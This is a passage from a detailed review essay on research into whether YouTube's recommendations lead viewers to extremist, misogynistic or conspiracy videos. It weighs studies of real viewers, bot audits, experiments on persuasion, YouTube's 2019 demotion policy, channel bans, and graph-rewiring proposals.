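| Watched an alternative video | 22.1% | 15.4% |
| Watched an extremist video | 9.2% | 6.1% |
| Recommendations beside alternative videos that led to alternative videos | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Recommendations beside extremist videos that led to extremist videos | 29.3% | 41.1% |

The journal article's figures are better because they cover more people and a longer period of direct recording. The report's shares of viewers came from browser history, which included the three months before each person installed the extension. The journal article's shares came only from what the extension recorded, which may be why they are lower, though the additional participants could also have made a difference.

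The more favourable conclusion about YouTube in 2023 comes mainly from data on subscriptions, which the first report didn't have. The figures for extremist recommendations beside extremist videos had risen since that report.

By then the ADL (2021) had announced the first version, writing in its headline that YouTube "still amplifies extremist content". Representative Anna Eshoo had also cited it at a congressional hearing in March 2021, according to Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023).

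In the first report, participants followed the top recommendation about one time in ten, even though YouTube plays it automatically if the viewer does nothing. It would therefore be unusual for a real viewer to follow a trail of 20 up-next videos, as in the sock-puppet audits. Recommendations to alternative and extremist videos also seldom appeared in the top positions.

### Does YouTube create the demand or meet it?

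The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips explain the far right's success on YouTube by supply and demand. They argue that many people already wanted far-right politics and that YouTube made it easy for creators to supply it. On this view, the audience would look for these videos even if the recommender never suggested them, and changes in what creators offer could matter more than changes to the recommender.

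Chen and colleagues report that Munger and Phillips found a decline in far-right viewing after mid-2017, which the pair attributed to a growing supply of conservative videos from more mainstream sources. Data in the appendix to the far-right audit give this some support. By the time of the audit, Alt-lite videos published in 2017 had about 1.39 billion views, and those published in 2018 had 1.09 billion. Between the same two years, views rose from 1.14 billion to 1.58 billion for Intellectual Dark Web videos and stayed roughly level for Alt-right videos, at 108 million and 106 million. The newer videos had had less time to collect views, which may explain some of the Alt-lite's fall but makes the Intellectual Dark Web's rise more impressive.

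Whether far-right consumption on YouTube grew is disputed. Chen and colleagues cite an early version of the Nielsen study as showing a significant increase from 2016 to 2019, whereas the final version describes a small and stable share of viewers. These findings needn't conflict, since a stable share of viewers can watch more, and an American desktop panel may differ from YouTube's worldwide audience.

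Subscriptions, searches and outside links are what we would expect if people were seeking these videos out, but earlier recommendations may have created some of that demand. For example, someone may search for a creator every day in 2020 because YouTube recommended that creator in 2017.

### Where did the subscribers come from?

The most important objection to the reassuring reading of the 2020 data is that recommendations may have led viewers to extremist channels before the study began. A man might have discovered a white nationalist's channel through a YouTube recommendation in 2017, subscribed, and watched 200 more of its videos during the study in 2020. The extension would record 200 views by a subscriber and no rabbit hole, even though he found the channel through a recommendation. Liu and colleagues also note that the importance of subscriptions doesn't rule out recommendations as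 the way some viewers first found the content.

Chen and colleagues accept this, and add that YouTube's earlier recommendations may have increased some participants' resentment before the 2018 survey measured it, and that the people most likely to follow such recommendations may already have subscribed by 2020. If so, the count of new rabbit holes could be low partly because susceptible viewers had already been through one. This is possible, but nobody has shown how often it happened. To find out, researchers would need watch histories that go back to each person's first extremist video, and the recommendations that person saw at the time.

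No study of real viewers shows both how people reached extremist videos before 2019 and what YouTube was recommending to them. The comments cover that period but don't show how people arrived. The Nielsen records show how people arrived but not what YouTube recommended. The browser extension recorded recommendations, but only after YouTube had changed its software and removed some of the best-known extremists, including Stefan Molyneux and David Duke. The 2020 results therefore don't justify dismissing what Zeynep Tufekci and others reported in 2018.

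The extension study also had only about 72 participants who watched any extremist video, and the few who did most of the watching could easily have differed from heavy viewers elsewhere. Trump voters seem to have been reluctant to take part, since after weighting they made up 33% of the full survey but only 19% of those who installed the extension. Extremists who distrust academics were presumably even harder to recruit.

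The survey covered only adults, so it provides no evidence about the teenage boys in the tests of misogynistic videos. It also didn't cover viewing on phones, and it ended before YouTube launched Shorts in the United States. Viewers can ignore an extremist recommendation in the sidebar, but the Shorts player starts the next video as soon as they swipe. Being recommended a video there is nearly the same as viewing it, and subscriptions may matter much less.

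YouTube has some responsibility for the viewing of extremist videos even if subscribers account for most of it. In the University of Exeter's *Subscriptions drive views of extremist videos on YouTube, study shows*, study co-author Brendan Nyhan says YouTube hosts this material for free and is "funneling it to subscribers in ways that are of great concern". A subscriber who would have watched one extremist video a week may watch five because YouTube keeps recommending them. The four-condition test excludes those extra views because it counts only people who were not already subscribers.

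## Do recommendations make people watch or believe more extreme things?

In the most direct comparison so far, bots that copied real people's viewing histories and then blindly followed YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the ones those people watched. In experiments, half an hour of slanted recommendations did little to change people's opinions. But recommendations affect what people watch, and no experiment has tested how months of extremist recommendations would affect someone's beliefs.

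### Why graphs and viewing records can't identify a cause

To show that recommendations cause people to watch more extreme videos, researchers need to know what the same people would have watched without them. Viewing records don't contain that information, and maps of recommendations don't include viewers. Sock puppets, such as those of Haroon and colleagues, show what someone would see by following recommendations but not what a similar person would have chosen without them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that if people who ignored recommendations watched equally partisan videos, we couldn't blame the recommender for that partisanship, even if its suggestions were partisan.

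### Four copies of one viewer

Hosseinmardi and colleagues supplied a comparison with *counterfactual bots*, automated accounts that first copy a real person's viewing and then follow recommendations. The experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers took 120 consecutive videos from a real person's history.
2. Four bots, each logged in to a Google account, watched the first 60, so YouTube had the same information about all of them.
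3. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's other 60 videos.
4. The other three bots followed recommendations for 60 videos. One always took the up-next video, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
5. The researchers subtracted the slant of each of these three bots' videos from the slant of the control's. A positive gap means that the person's own choices were further to the right than the recommendations.

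The histories came from a Nielsen panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. Heavy viewers of far-right videos were rare, so the researchers used all 17 of the most heavily far-right histories and all 41 in the next group. They added 35 lighter far-right histories and 32 centrist ones, for a total of 125. They repeated the experiment two or three times for most histories, which produced 1,304 bot runs. The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes.

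The gap was positive for all three rules:

| How the bot chose | Gap in slant | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random from the sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random from the homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

The last column divides each gap by 0.08, the standard deviation of the slant scores. The gaps are constants from a regression that also included the number of centrist, right and far-right videos in the first 60, so they may differ from the average gap. The gap widened by 0.002 or 0.003 for each extra far-right video a person watched among the first 60, so 20 more would add between 0.04 and 0.06.

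For the centrist histories, the preprint by Hosseinmardi and colleagues reports only small differences between the control and the other bots (effect size below 0.2). The bots that followed recommendations from a centrist history mostly stayed near the centre. This result bears most directly on critics' accusation that YouTube leads ordinary viewers towards the extremes.

The gap also didn't change measurably over the 60 videos. The reported change per video is 0.000, but rounding could hide a change of up to 0.0005. Over the whole run, that would add up to 0.03, which is as large as the main result for up-next videos.

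The overall pattern was similar for far-left histories, and for the 17 heaviest far-right histories when the bots also subscribed to each person's three most-visited channels. It also held when the researchers scored channels by how anti-establishment they were instead of by slant.

The bots also helped explain an earlier result. In the 2021 study of Nielsen data, people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more partisan videos. In the new experiment, real people's viewing after such a burst was more partisan than that of bots following recommendations from the same history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst signals a change in the person's interests, not an overreaction by the recommender.

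### What happens when a far-right viewer changes course?

In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from each of 44 far-right histories and then switched to a centrist history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 to 40 centrist videos, regardless of how long the far-right history was. On the homepage, the average slant became roughly neutral after 30 centrist videos, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared after 90. The homepage also changed more slowly for bots with the longer far-right history.

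The sidebar's quick change is encouraging for someone who wants to leave the far right, provided they choose the 30 moderate videos themselves. The control bots kept watching far-right videos, and their sidebars stayed almost as partisan as before, as we would expect in a filter bubble.

### Is the recommender a moderating influence?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations play "if anything, a moderating role". The main difficulty is that the control bot doesn't represent a world without recommendations. It repeats the choices of a real person who was using YouTube with recommendations switched on. Consider an invented viewer who always picks the most extreme suggestion:

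| Situation | Far-right videos out of 60 |
|---|---|
| He uses YouTube without recommendations | 5 |
| He uses it normally and picks the most extreme suggestions | 20 |
| A bot with his history picks suggestions at random | 10 |

The experiment compares the second and third rows, so it would show that recommendations are more moderate than his own choices. Yet the first two rows show that recommendations have quadrupled his far-right viewing. His taste for such videos may also have come from recommendations he followed years earlier. We don't know how common such viewers are, but the experiment can't rule out that they exist. It can show that people who passively follow recommendations see less partisan videos than they would choose themselves, which is good evidence against the idea that autoplay leads people to extreme videos.

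The outcome also measures partisanship rather than extremism. The researchers gave every video on a channel the same score, based on data from Reddit, and called a video "far right" if it scored more than two standard deviations to the right of the average. If a bot moved from a strongly partisan Republican channel to a pick-up artist's channel with a less partisan audience, the move would count as moderation.

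The results for the most committed viewers depend on only 17 histories, some of which may come from the same person. Even if the average bot became more moderate, a few could have become more extreme. The experiment took place in early 2023, and the bots went through months of viewing in two or three days. The researchers say that their findings apply only to the period after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. They also had no data from phones.

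### Why do audits find amplification that viewing records don't?

Bots that follow recommendations are sometimes shown more extreme videos, but real viewers mostly find such videos in other ways. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) used a simulation to show how both findings could be true.

The simulation has 600 viewers, whose politics range from left to right, and 600 videos, of which 75 are far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right. Each viewer assigns a value to each video. Centrist videos appeal to a wide range of people, while far-right videos appeal strongly to a few viewers at the right end and hardly at all to everyone else.

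The recommender has no information about politics. It finds the ten viewers whose histories are most similar to the current viewer's and scores each video like this:

score = total similarity of the neighbours who watched the video / total similarity of all ten neighbours

If three of ten equally similar neighbours have watched a video, it scores 0.3. The recommender then offers the viewer 20 videos they haven't seen. The researchers first built up each viewer's history by letting them choose videos according to their own values, then tested two kinds of new viewer.

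The first kind of viewer chose videos at random, like a bot in an audit. Wherever these viewers started, the recommender offered them more and more far-left and far-right videos. For those who started with a far-right video, far-right videos rose from about 13% of recommendations at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth. The starting figure is close to the far right's 12.5% share of all the videos.

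The second kind of viewer was more likely to choose videos they valued highly. On average, these viewers watched fewer extreme videos than if they had chosen in the same way from the whole catalogue, so by the researchers' definition the recommender had "deamplified" extreme videos. Most viewers passed over extreme videos when they appeared, and people who wanted them might have had to look elsewhere.

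The researchers say the same could happen with any niche subject, even one that isn't extreme, such as Japanese carpentry. A bot that clicks at random is as likely to pick a niche video as any other, so it can follow a path that few people would take.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their simulation to an "existence proof" because it shows one way the two findings could both be true. They didn't test other settings. Extreme videos made up a quarter of their catalogue, which is surely far more than on YouTube. They also kept each viewer's preferences fixed, so watching a video couldn't radicalise anyone in the simulation.

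The baseline also favours the recommender because it assumes that, without recommendations, viewers could choose from the whole catalogue and would know how much they valued every video. Real viewers can't choose a channel they've never heard of, so a recommendation could introduce them to one even if they went on to watch fewer extreme videos than the baseline predicts.

### Changing what YouTube recommends to real people

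The counterfactual bots replaced the viewer's choices but left YouTube's recommendations alone. *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of changing the recommendations shown to real users. Of the 2,142 frequent YouTube users recruited for the month-long experiment, 1,188 watched enough videos to be included in the analysis. For two weeks, a browser extension played a news video every ten minutes in a hidden tab on some participants' computers, so that YouTube would treat them as news viewers.

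| Group and measure | Week before | During treatment | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations, treated group | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of videos watched, treated group | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |
| News as a share of videos watched, control group | 4.2% | 3.6% | not given here |

In the week after the treatment, the share of viewing that went to news was still about seven percentage points higher in the treated group than in the control group. Nothing was playing in the hidden tab by then, so this is the clearest evidence that the recommendations had changed what people watched. A third group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, but it had no detectable effect on how much news they watched.

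This makes it hard to argue that viewing simply reflects what people already want. Extremist recommendations might not work as well, though, since many people who would click on a news report would ignore a white nationalist's lecture. Yu and colleagues found no effect on viewing of radical and conspiratorial channels, but their treatment promoted balanced news, so there was little reason to expect one. An experiment that promoted extremist channels would be a better test, but it would be very hard to justify ethically.

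### Half an hour of slanted recommendations

Even if recommendations change what people watch, the videos may not change what they think. Liu and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 8,883 Americans. They built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about the issue and came back about a week later to watch a first video. Liberals and conservatives got one from their own side, and moderates got one from a randomly chosen side. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Half of them got balanced recommendations, with two videos from each side. The other half got slanted recommendations, with three videos from the same side as the one they had just watched and one from the other side. Participants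 spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and then answered the questions again.

Slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose, raising the share of liberal videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowering it by 12 points among conservatives. But the researchers found little sign that opinions changed, and they report no detectable polarising effect in the short term.

The third experiment, on the minimum wage, found two small exceptions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The second experiment covered the same issue and found neither effect, so these results may not be reliable.

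The treatment was weaker than "three to one" suggests. The slanted recommendations followed the side of the last video, so a single click on an opposing video reversed the next list. For someone who clicked at random, we can calculate the chance of choosing a video from the side they started on:

| Choice | Slanted | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 50% |
| Second | 62.5% | 50% |
| Third | 56% | 50% |
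| Fourth | 53% | 50% |
| Average | 62% | 50% |

The 12-point difference is about half a video out of four. Among liberals, the actual difference was only about a quarter of a video, which is unlikely to have changed many people's minds about gun control.

The fourth experiment was a stronger test. Its 1,032 participants had no choice of videos and watched a fixed sequence about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. In one sitting, the increasingly extreme sequence had no detectable effect on opinions beyond that of the constant one. Moderates did move modestly towards whichever side they had watched, so the videos could persuade people.

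Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from months or years of recommendations, or from recommendations on other subjects. A small group of susceptible people could be affected without showing up in the averages, and earlier versions of YouTube's recommender could have been more harmful. The recommendations on the study's site also weren't personalised to anyone's viewing history.

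The choice of topics is an especially important limitation. The researchers avoided white nationalism for ethical reasons and chose ordinary political issues that many participants would already have had opinions about. Someone who has never thought much about feminism might be easier to influence than someone who has argued about guns for years.

### Months of exposure

Longer experiments suggest that sustained viewing can change opinions. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election. They encouraged some to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for about five months, and paid some for correct answers to fortnightly quizzes about the videos. Others followed creators who rarely discussed politics.

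Participants given the quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator. Their policy views ended up about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people following the non-political creators, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Part of the difference came from the comparison group becoming more conservative.

Creators who mostly made videos about other subjects influenced participants about as much as openly political creators did, despite making far fewer political videos, and participants trusted them more. This fits Caleb Cain's account of starting with self-help videos, although the creators in the experiment promoted mainstream progressive policies. Chmel and colleagues chose the creators and paid people to watch them, so the experiment tests the effect of watching, not of recommendations.

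In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and Widmer (2026) randomly assigned American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted users' political opinions. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects, so the result may depend on the platform. X is very different from YouTube, and a shift in political opinion is not the same as radicalisation. But the experiment is a good reason not to conclude from the small effect of a 23-minute session that recommendations don't affect beliefs.

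### People whose support for violence rose

None of these experiments measured support for political violence, which is closer to what critics of YouTube fear. Chandio and Nithyanand measured it in an observational study, *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained records of what the participants watched on YouTube in between.

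Each person answered questions about two of five issues: race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change. The questions used a seven-point scale and included whether they would support an organisation that shared their beliefs even if it sometimes broke the law or resorted to violence. The researchers took the larger of each person's two changes in score over the year. They classed people as "more extreme" if that change was more than one standard deviation above the average, which meant a rise of more than 1.45 points.

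One study compared 52 people who had become more extreme with 286 classed as unchanged, after excluding anyone with fewer than 50 recorded videos. It used word lists to measure the language in the videos' titles and transcripts. Videos the first group watched contained 13% more language expressing grievance and 6.8% more expressing anger.

The labels can be misleading. Someone who moved from 1 to 3 on the scale would count as more extreme while still disagreeing with the statements, yet someone whose score rose by a full point would count as unchanged. Taking the larger of two changes also exaggerates the movement towards extremism. The average change on individual issues was between 0.06 and 0.13 points, but the average of the larger changes was 0.47. Some of the 52 may simply have answered a few questions differently the second time.

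The statistical test is a more serious problem. The researchers repeatedly picked a random person from a group and then a random video that person had watched, until they had 100,000 sets of language scores for each group. This stopped the heaviest viewers from dominating the averages. But they tested the difference between the groups as if each had 100,000 independent observations, even though the first group had only 52 people.

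If people's averages vary one fifth as much as individual videos do, the margin of error for the average of 52 people would be about nine times the one used in the test. The test is so sensitive that even changes of 0.2% between quarters are statistically significant in the paper's results. The 13% difference could be real, but we can't tell from this test whether it would appear in another 52 people.

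The timing also doesn't clearly support the idea that angry videos made people more extreme. Over the year, anger and grievance fell by a fifth or more in the first group's videos, while anger rose in the other group's. People who were becoming more willing to support violence may also have looked for angrier videos.

Many of those videos may have been ordinary news, such as war coverage, which contains plenty of angry language without being extremist. The researchers identified 34 channels that the first group watched especially heavily, and about 70% were news channels, including CNN, Fox and MSNBC.

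Chandio and Nithyanand also tested whether changes in what channels produced came before changes in what people watched, or the other way round. In the more extreme group, changes in how angry the channels' videos were helped predict changes in how angry the videos people watched were, and vice versa. The researchers acknowledge that this timing doesn't establish a cause. They also had no record of what YouTube recommended, so we can't tell whether YouTube suggested the angrier videos or people found them on their own.

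## Have YouTube's own changes reduced these recommendations?

YouTube began to demote some videos in January 2019. Over the next few months, its recommendations of conspiracy theories beside news videos fell sharply, then partly rebounded. There seems to be no comparable record from before the change for white nationalist and misogynistic videos, so its effect on them is much harder to judge.

### What YouTube announced and what it counted

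In its January announcement, YouTube promised to recommend less "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were videos that promoted miracle cures, claimed the earth is flat or made false claims about 9/11. The videos would stay online and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. The policy applied to less than 1% of the site's videos and began with a very small set in the United States. By March 2021, according to a company factsheet, YouTube had extended it to every country where it operates.

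YouTube has published two main figures for the effect of its changes. In June 2019, *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that views of such videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. That December, *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported an average fall of 70% in watch time. The figures aren't directly comparable because the first measures views and the second measures watch time.

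The 70% figure covers only American viewing that came from recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel. According to a footnote, it compares the average for 28 days in September and October 2019 with the level in January, when YouTube first took action.

Outsiders could not check either figure because YouTube didn't publish a list of the videos or the number of minutes watched. It also didn't say whether it had followed the same videos throughout. If it had, their watch time would probably have fallen anyway as they got older. If it instead counted whichever videos were borderline at each date, deleting some of them under stricter rules would also have lowered the total.

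Taken at face value, the 70% drop means that recommendations produced more than three times as much of this viewing in January as they did by the autumn. This is evidence against the view that recommendations hardly matter. But the figure doesn't measure how much borderline content people watched overall, because some may have found the same videos through search.

The factsheet also sets a goal of keeping views of borderline videos from such recommendations below 0.5%, but doesn't specify what total that percentage refers to. If it refers to all views, the goal is undemanding, because YouTube had already said in 2019 that borderline videos from every source made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched.

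### Fifteen months of conspiracy videos

*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) is the best independent record of the change. Chaslot is the former YouTube engineer whose criticism helped start the controversy. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, the team took the latest video from each of about 1,100 news and information channels and collected the first 20 recommended next videos, using American IP addresses and no cookies. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos and analysed more than 8 million recommendations in all.

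A classifier used each video's transcript, title, description, tags and comments to estimate how likely the video was to promote a conspiracy theory, with nearly two thirds of the weight on the comments. On 340 videos that the team labelled by hand, it had a precision of 78% and a recall of 86%. To allow for false positives, the researchers multiplied the number of times YouTube recommended each flagged video by the video's estimated likelihood. A video with a likelihood of 0.8 that was recommended 50 times would count as 40 conspiratorial recommendations. These likelihoods were about right in the hand-labelled sample, so false positives are a smaller worry here than in the incel audit.

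The conspiratorial share of recommendations reached almost 10% at the end of 2018. It fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% around the start of June. A version of the measure that gives more weight to recommendations beside popular videos peaked at about 6%, hit its low in May 2019 and then climbed. By early 2020 it was only 40% below where it had been when YouTube made its announcement.

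The peak came shortly before the announcement, so part of the fall could have been a surge dying down on its own. The figures for individual channels are better evidence that YouTube intervened. Ten channels supplied more than 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. Fading public interest is unlikely to have done that to all ten. Meanwhile, five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of the five mixed conspiracy theories with ordinary videos, and Faddoul and colleagues suspect that YouTube had exempted them.

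The team could not explain the rebound. Creators may have learned to avoid demotion, YouTube may have replaced manual decisions with weaker automatic ones, or it may have relaxed its criteria.

Demotion also varied by subject. The researchers found few recommendations for videos about a flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the three examples YouTube gave in its announcement. They found none for conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus, but still found many for videos about alien-built pyramids, the end of the world and QAnon.

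Some of the measured decline could come from the method. A video that dropped out of the daily top 1,000 disappeared from the data, even if YouTube still recommended it beside a few other videos. A classifier trained on older conspiracy theories could also miss new ones that use different words.

The record doesn't cover people with a history of watching conspiracy videos, because the browser had no watch history. A later study of vaccine videos, summarised by the Illinois News Bureau, found that watch histories significantly affect recommendations. Faddoul and colleagues found that YouTube was more likely to recommend a conspiracy video beside another one. That tendency weakened over the period, roughly in line with the fall in conspiracy videos' overall share of recommendations.

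### The misinformation audit that researchers repeated

In mid-2019, Hussein, Juneja and Mitra audited YouTube using accounts with watch histories (summarised in Juneja and Mitra, 2020, *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content*). They created more than 150 Google accounts and studied five subjects: 9/11, the moon landing, a flat earth, vaccines and "chemtrails", the belief that aircraft trails contain chemicals sprayed on purpose. To build an account's history, they played 20 popular videos about one conspiracy theory that all promoted it, all debunked it or all took no side. Watching videos that promoted a theory led YouTube to recommend more such videos on every subject except vaccines.

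Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, repeated much of this in March 2021 and expected to find an improvement. They ran ten bots for each subject. Each bot watched 40 promoting videos, for up to 30 minutes apiece. The researchers scored a recommended video 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 otherwise. These are the averages for the top six recommendations after the bots had watched promoting videos:

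| Subject | Mid-2019 | March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Chemtrails | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Flat earth | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Vaccines | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| All five | −0.07 | −0.04 |

Only the improvement for the moon landing and the worsening for vaccines were statistically significant. Tomlein and colleagues concluded that YouTube had made little progress despite its pledges.

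This doesn't necessarily contradict Faddoul and colleagues' record of conspiracy recommendations, because the first measurement dates from mid-2019, months after YouTube had begun demoting videos and close to the low point in that record. The comparison therefore tests whether YouTube improved further by 2021, not whether the original change worked.

The average score can also be misleading, because it worsens when debunking videos disappear as well as when promoting videos increase. For vaccines, the share of promoting videos rose from 1% to 8%, while the share of debunking videos fell from 29% to 9%. The loss of debunking videos, many of which were replaced by neutral ones, accounted for about three quarters of the deterioration.

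Comparing results from the two dates also doesn't isolate the effect of changes to YouTube's software, because the supply of videos changed too. Tomlein and colleagues think COVID-19 affected the vaccine results, and they found that a Lana Del Rey song with "Chemtrails" in its title had affected the chemtrails results. The teams also labelled videos somewhat differently. When the second team relabelled the first team's starting videos, the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69.

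In the second phase, the bots watched 40 debunking videos. For 9/11, promoting videos had risen from 14% to 43% of the top ten recommendations during the first phase, and they fell to 13% after the second. As with the bots that switched from far-right to centrist histories, the recommendations followed what the account had watched recently.

### Do these results apply to extremism and misogyny?

Conspiracy theories and far-right beliefs overlap. The "Great Replacement" is a conspiracy theory, and QAnon was one of the main subjects Faddoul and colleagues found. Yesilada and Lewandowsky note that some audits use conspiracy videos as a proxy for extremist ones.

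But the proxy is poor for judging YouTube's policy. YouTube treated conspiracy theories about the coronavirus very differently from those about ancient aliens, so a fall in one kind of video is weak evidence of a fall in another. YouTube seems to have done best on the subjects that drew the most attention. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), a crowd-sourced audit, found that YouTube's search results contained more videos opposing election misinformation than supporting it.

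A white nationalist's lecture that stops just short of hate speech would probably count as borderline, but a clip of Jordan Peterson criticising feminism probably would not, nor would most advice on how to be an "alpha" man. That may be why the Australian and Irish test accounts still received so many manosphere videos in studies published after the policy had reached every market. Shorts, which YouTube introduced after the 2019 change, could be another reason.

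The main audits of extremist and misogynistic recommendations also began after YouTube had started demoting borderline videos, so they provide no baseline from before the change. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected their far-right recommendations between May and July 2019, the incel audit started that September, and Ledwich and Zaitsev's data are from late 2019. The earlier maps of far-right channels can't provide a baseline either, because they measured how channels clustered.

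### What a ban does to the graph

YouTube also deleted videos and channels. According to Nieman Lab, it announced in June 2019 that it would remove videos that glorify Nazi ideology or deny that the Holocaust or the Sandy Hook school shooting happened. In June 2020 it banned Stefan Molyneux, David Duke and Richard Spencer, and said it had terminated more than 25,000 channels for hate speech since tightening its rules. The browser-extension study of real American viewers began about three weeks later.

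A banned channel leaves the recommendation graph whatever the recommender does. Suppose an audit records 10,000 recommendations, of which ten extremist channels receive 100 each, and YouTube always fills an empty place with something harmless:

| Situation | Extremist channels | Recommendations to each | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| YouTube bans seven channels | 3 | 100 | 3% |
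| YouTube demotes all ten | 10 | 30 | 3% |

The audit would show the same fall in both cases, and a viewer would be equally unlikely to come across an extremist video. But after the bans, the software would still recommend the three remaining channels as readily as before, along with any new channel that attracts the same audience.

Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing only channels that were online at both dates, but this would be imperfect because the surviving channels are presumably the milder ones. An old list of channels also includes some that no longer exist and leaves out their replacements, so the measured share tends to fall over time even if viewers see as much extremism as before.

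The distinction also matters because YouTube can reverse a ban. In September 2025, lawyers for Alphabet, Google's parent company, told the House Judiciary Committee that YouTube would give creators a chance to return if it had banned them for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 and election rules it had since dropped. The conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes soon opened new channels, but YouTube removed them, saying the return program had not started.

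That October, YouTube opened a pilot that let some creators apply for a new channel a year after their ban, without their old subscribers. YouTube said it would consider how serious their violations had been. The offer in the letter did not cover people banned for hate speech. If many banned creators return, a later audit could find more extremist recommendations even if the software has not changed.

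### Replacing a few recommendations

*Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing a small number of links in the recommendation graph, without removing any videos, so that random walks leave harmful regions sooner.

They label each video harmful or neutral. For a harmful video u, they define z_u as the average number of steps a random walk from u takes to reach its first neutral video. The "segregation" of the graph is the worst case:

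Z = max z_u, over all harmful videos u.

The task is to make Z as small as possible with k replacements. Each replacement changes one recommendation on a harmful video so that it leads to a neutral video instead of another harmful one. Every list of recommendations must also stay relevant, which in the main tests meant keeping at least 90% of its original quality score.

In the graph of four imaginary videos, suppose that C (the attack on feminism and open borders) and D (the white nationalist's lecture) are harmful, while A (the television report) and B (the podcast) are not. C recommends B and D, and D recommends A and C, so each has even odds of leading to the other:

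z_C = 1 + ½ z_D and z_D = 1 + ½ z_C.

At first, z_C and z_D both equal 2. If YouTube replaces D with A in the recommendations beside C, every walk leaves the harmful region immediately after C. Then z_C is 1, z_D is 1.5, and Z falls from 2 to 1.5.

Fabbri and colleagues tested the method on graphs they built from data from the far-right audit. With five recommendations per video, ten replacements cut Z by more than 40%. With ten recommendations per video, 50 replacements cut it by nearly 80%.

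The second result is of limited use because Z started so high, at about 719 steps. Even after the cut, a random viewer starting from the worst video would need roughly 150 steps to escape, far more than people watch in one sitting. The researchers also counted all three of the audit's political groups as harmful, including the Intellectual Dark Web, so they labeled 43% to 48% of the videos harmful. They generated the recommendation lists with their own model, using the audit's data as input.

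Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, object that Z ignores everything after the first neutral video. A walk could go back and forth between harmful and neutral videos for ever and still score well. They give each video i a harm score c_i between 0 and 1, and assume that the viewer stops with a fixed probability after each video. They then minimise the total expected harm over walks from every starting point:

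f(G) = 1ᵀFc, where F = I + P + P² + … = (I − P)⁻¹.

P contains the probability of each step, allowing for viewers who stop. The entry of F in row i and column j is the expected number of visits to j by a walk that starts at i. Multiplying F by the harm scores c gives the expected harm from each starting point, and multiplying the result by the row of ones, 1ᵀ, adds up these expected harms.

In the four-video graph, suppose C has a harm score of 0.5, D has 1 and the others have 0, and viewers stop after 20% of videos. The expected harm is 0.8 starting from A, 1.0 from B, 1.7 from C and 2.0 from D, or 5.5 in total. We can compare two possible replacements:

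| Replacement | Z | f(G) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5.5 |
| Beside C, replace D with A | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Beside D, replace C with B | 1.5 | 4.8 |

Segregation rates the two replacements as equally good. Total exposure favours the first, which removes the only arrow to the white nationalist's lecture.

Finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard for both measures, meaning no known fast method always succeeds. Both teams therefore choose one replacement at a time, taking the most helpful one available. In graphs built from YouTube data, with several hundred thousand recommendations, Coupette and colleagues halved total exposure with 100 replacements, while keeping the new recommendations at least 95% as relevant as the originals. So few replacements presumably have such a large effect because many walks pass through the same few pages.

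These results describe random walks through a fixed graph, and real people might ignore the new recommendation or search for the old one. Only YouTube could make the replacements, and it would first have to decide which videos are harmful, which is also the hardest part of the audits.

### Balancing an account's history

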